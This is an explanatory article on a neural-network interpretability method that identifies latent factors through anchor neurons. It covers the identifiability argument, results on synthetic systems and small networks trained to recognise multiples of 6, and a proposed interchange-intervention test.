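To make the factors identifiable, they require *anchors*. Every factor needs at least one neuron that feeds it and no other factor, and at least one neuron that only it feeds. Suppose neuron 1 feeds factor P, neuron 2 feeds factor S, and neuron 3 feeds both. P feeds neurons 4 and 6, and S feeds neurons 5 and 6. The effects are:

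| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone with only this table could recover the factors. Neuron 3 affects everything that neurons 1 and 2 affect, so its row could be a combination of theirs. Neither of their rows contains the other, so neurons 1 and 2 must be anchors, and their rows list what each factor feeds. Likewise, the columns for neurons 4 and 5 list what feeds each factor.

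This determines the connections but not the factors' values. We could double a factor and halve it wherever it feeds into a neuron without changing any neuron, and the same is true of any other invertible relabelling that is undone in this way. But if each factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, its values are determined up to scale and shift.

Anchors are harder to find in an ordinary network, where nearly every neuron has some influence on every neuron in the next layer. The exact table for two such layers would be all ones, which a single factor can explain. The method therefore has to learn which weak influences to ignore, and it does so by limiting the number of connections. The researcher also has to choose the number of factors in advance.

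Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic systems with known factors. Where the theory predicts recovery up to scale and shift, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) averaged 0.83. In six of these settings, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, but fell to between 0.58 and 0.70 after the researchers mixed the factors with random rotations. This suggests that the method finds the factors themselves and not just combinations of them, though the results varied considerably between systems.

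They then trained five small networks to recognise multiples of 6 among numbers up to a million, written as lists of digits. People usually check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3. The researchers fitted three factors to each network's 96 neurons. On a version of MCC that also detects nonlinear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 for concepts related to the task and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 5 or 7. Ordinary MCC gave 0.41 and 0.03. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with evenness, but the match for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32, even on the nonlinear version of MCC.

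These scores are correlations, so they don't establish that the networks check evenness and divisibility by 3 separately. Saulus and colleagues suggest that a network might use a heuristic that works only up to a million. Even an exact method doesn't need two checks. The numbers 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 6. If d₀ is the last digit of a number below a million and d₁ to d₅ are the others, the number is therefore a multiple of 6 exactly when

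$$t = d_0 + 4(d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + d_5)$$

is. For 318, t = 8 + 4(1 + 3) = 24, and 318 is indeed 6 × 53. Since t is never more than 189, a network could compute this one sum and learn which values count. Evenness would still be decodable, because t is even whenever the number is.

An interchange intervention could help distinguish the two methods. The base could be 9, which is a multiple of 3 but odd, and the source could be 4, which is even but not a multiple of 3. If a network has a separate variable for evenness, copying it from the source should make the network answer "multiple of 6", although neither number is one. If the network has only t, copying t gives the source's answer, "not a multiple of 6". Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their factors can control a network.
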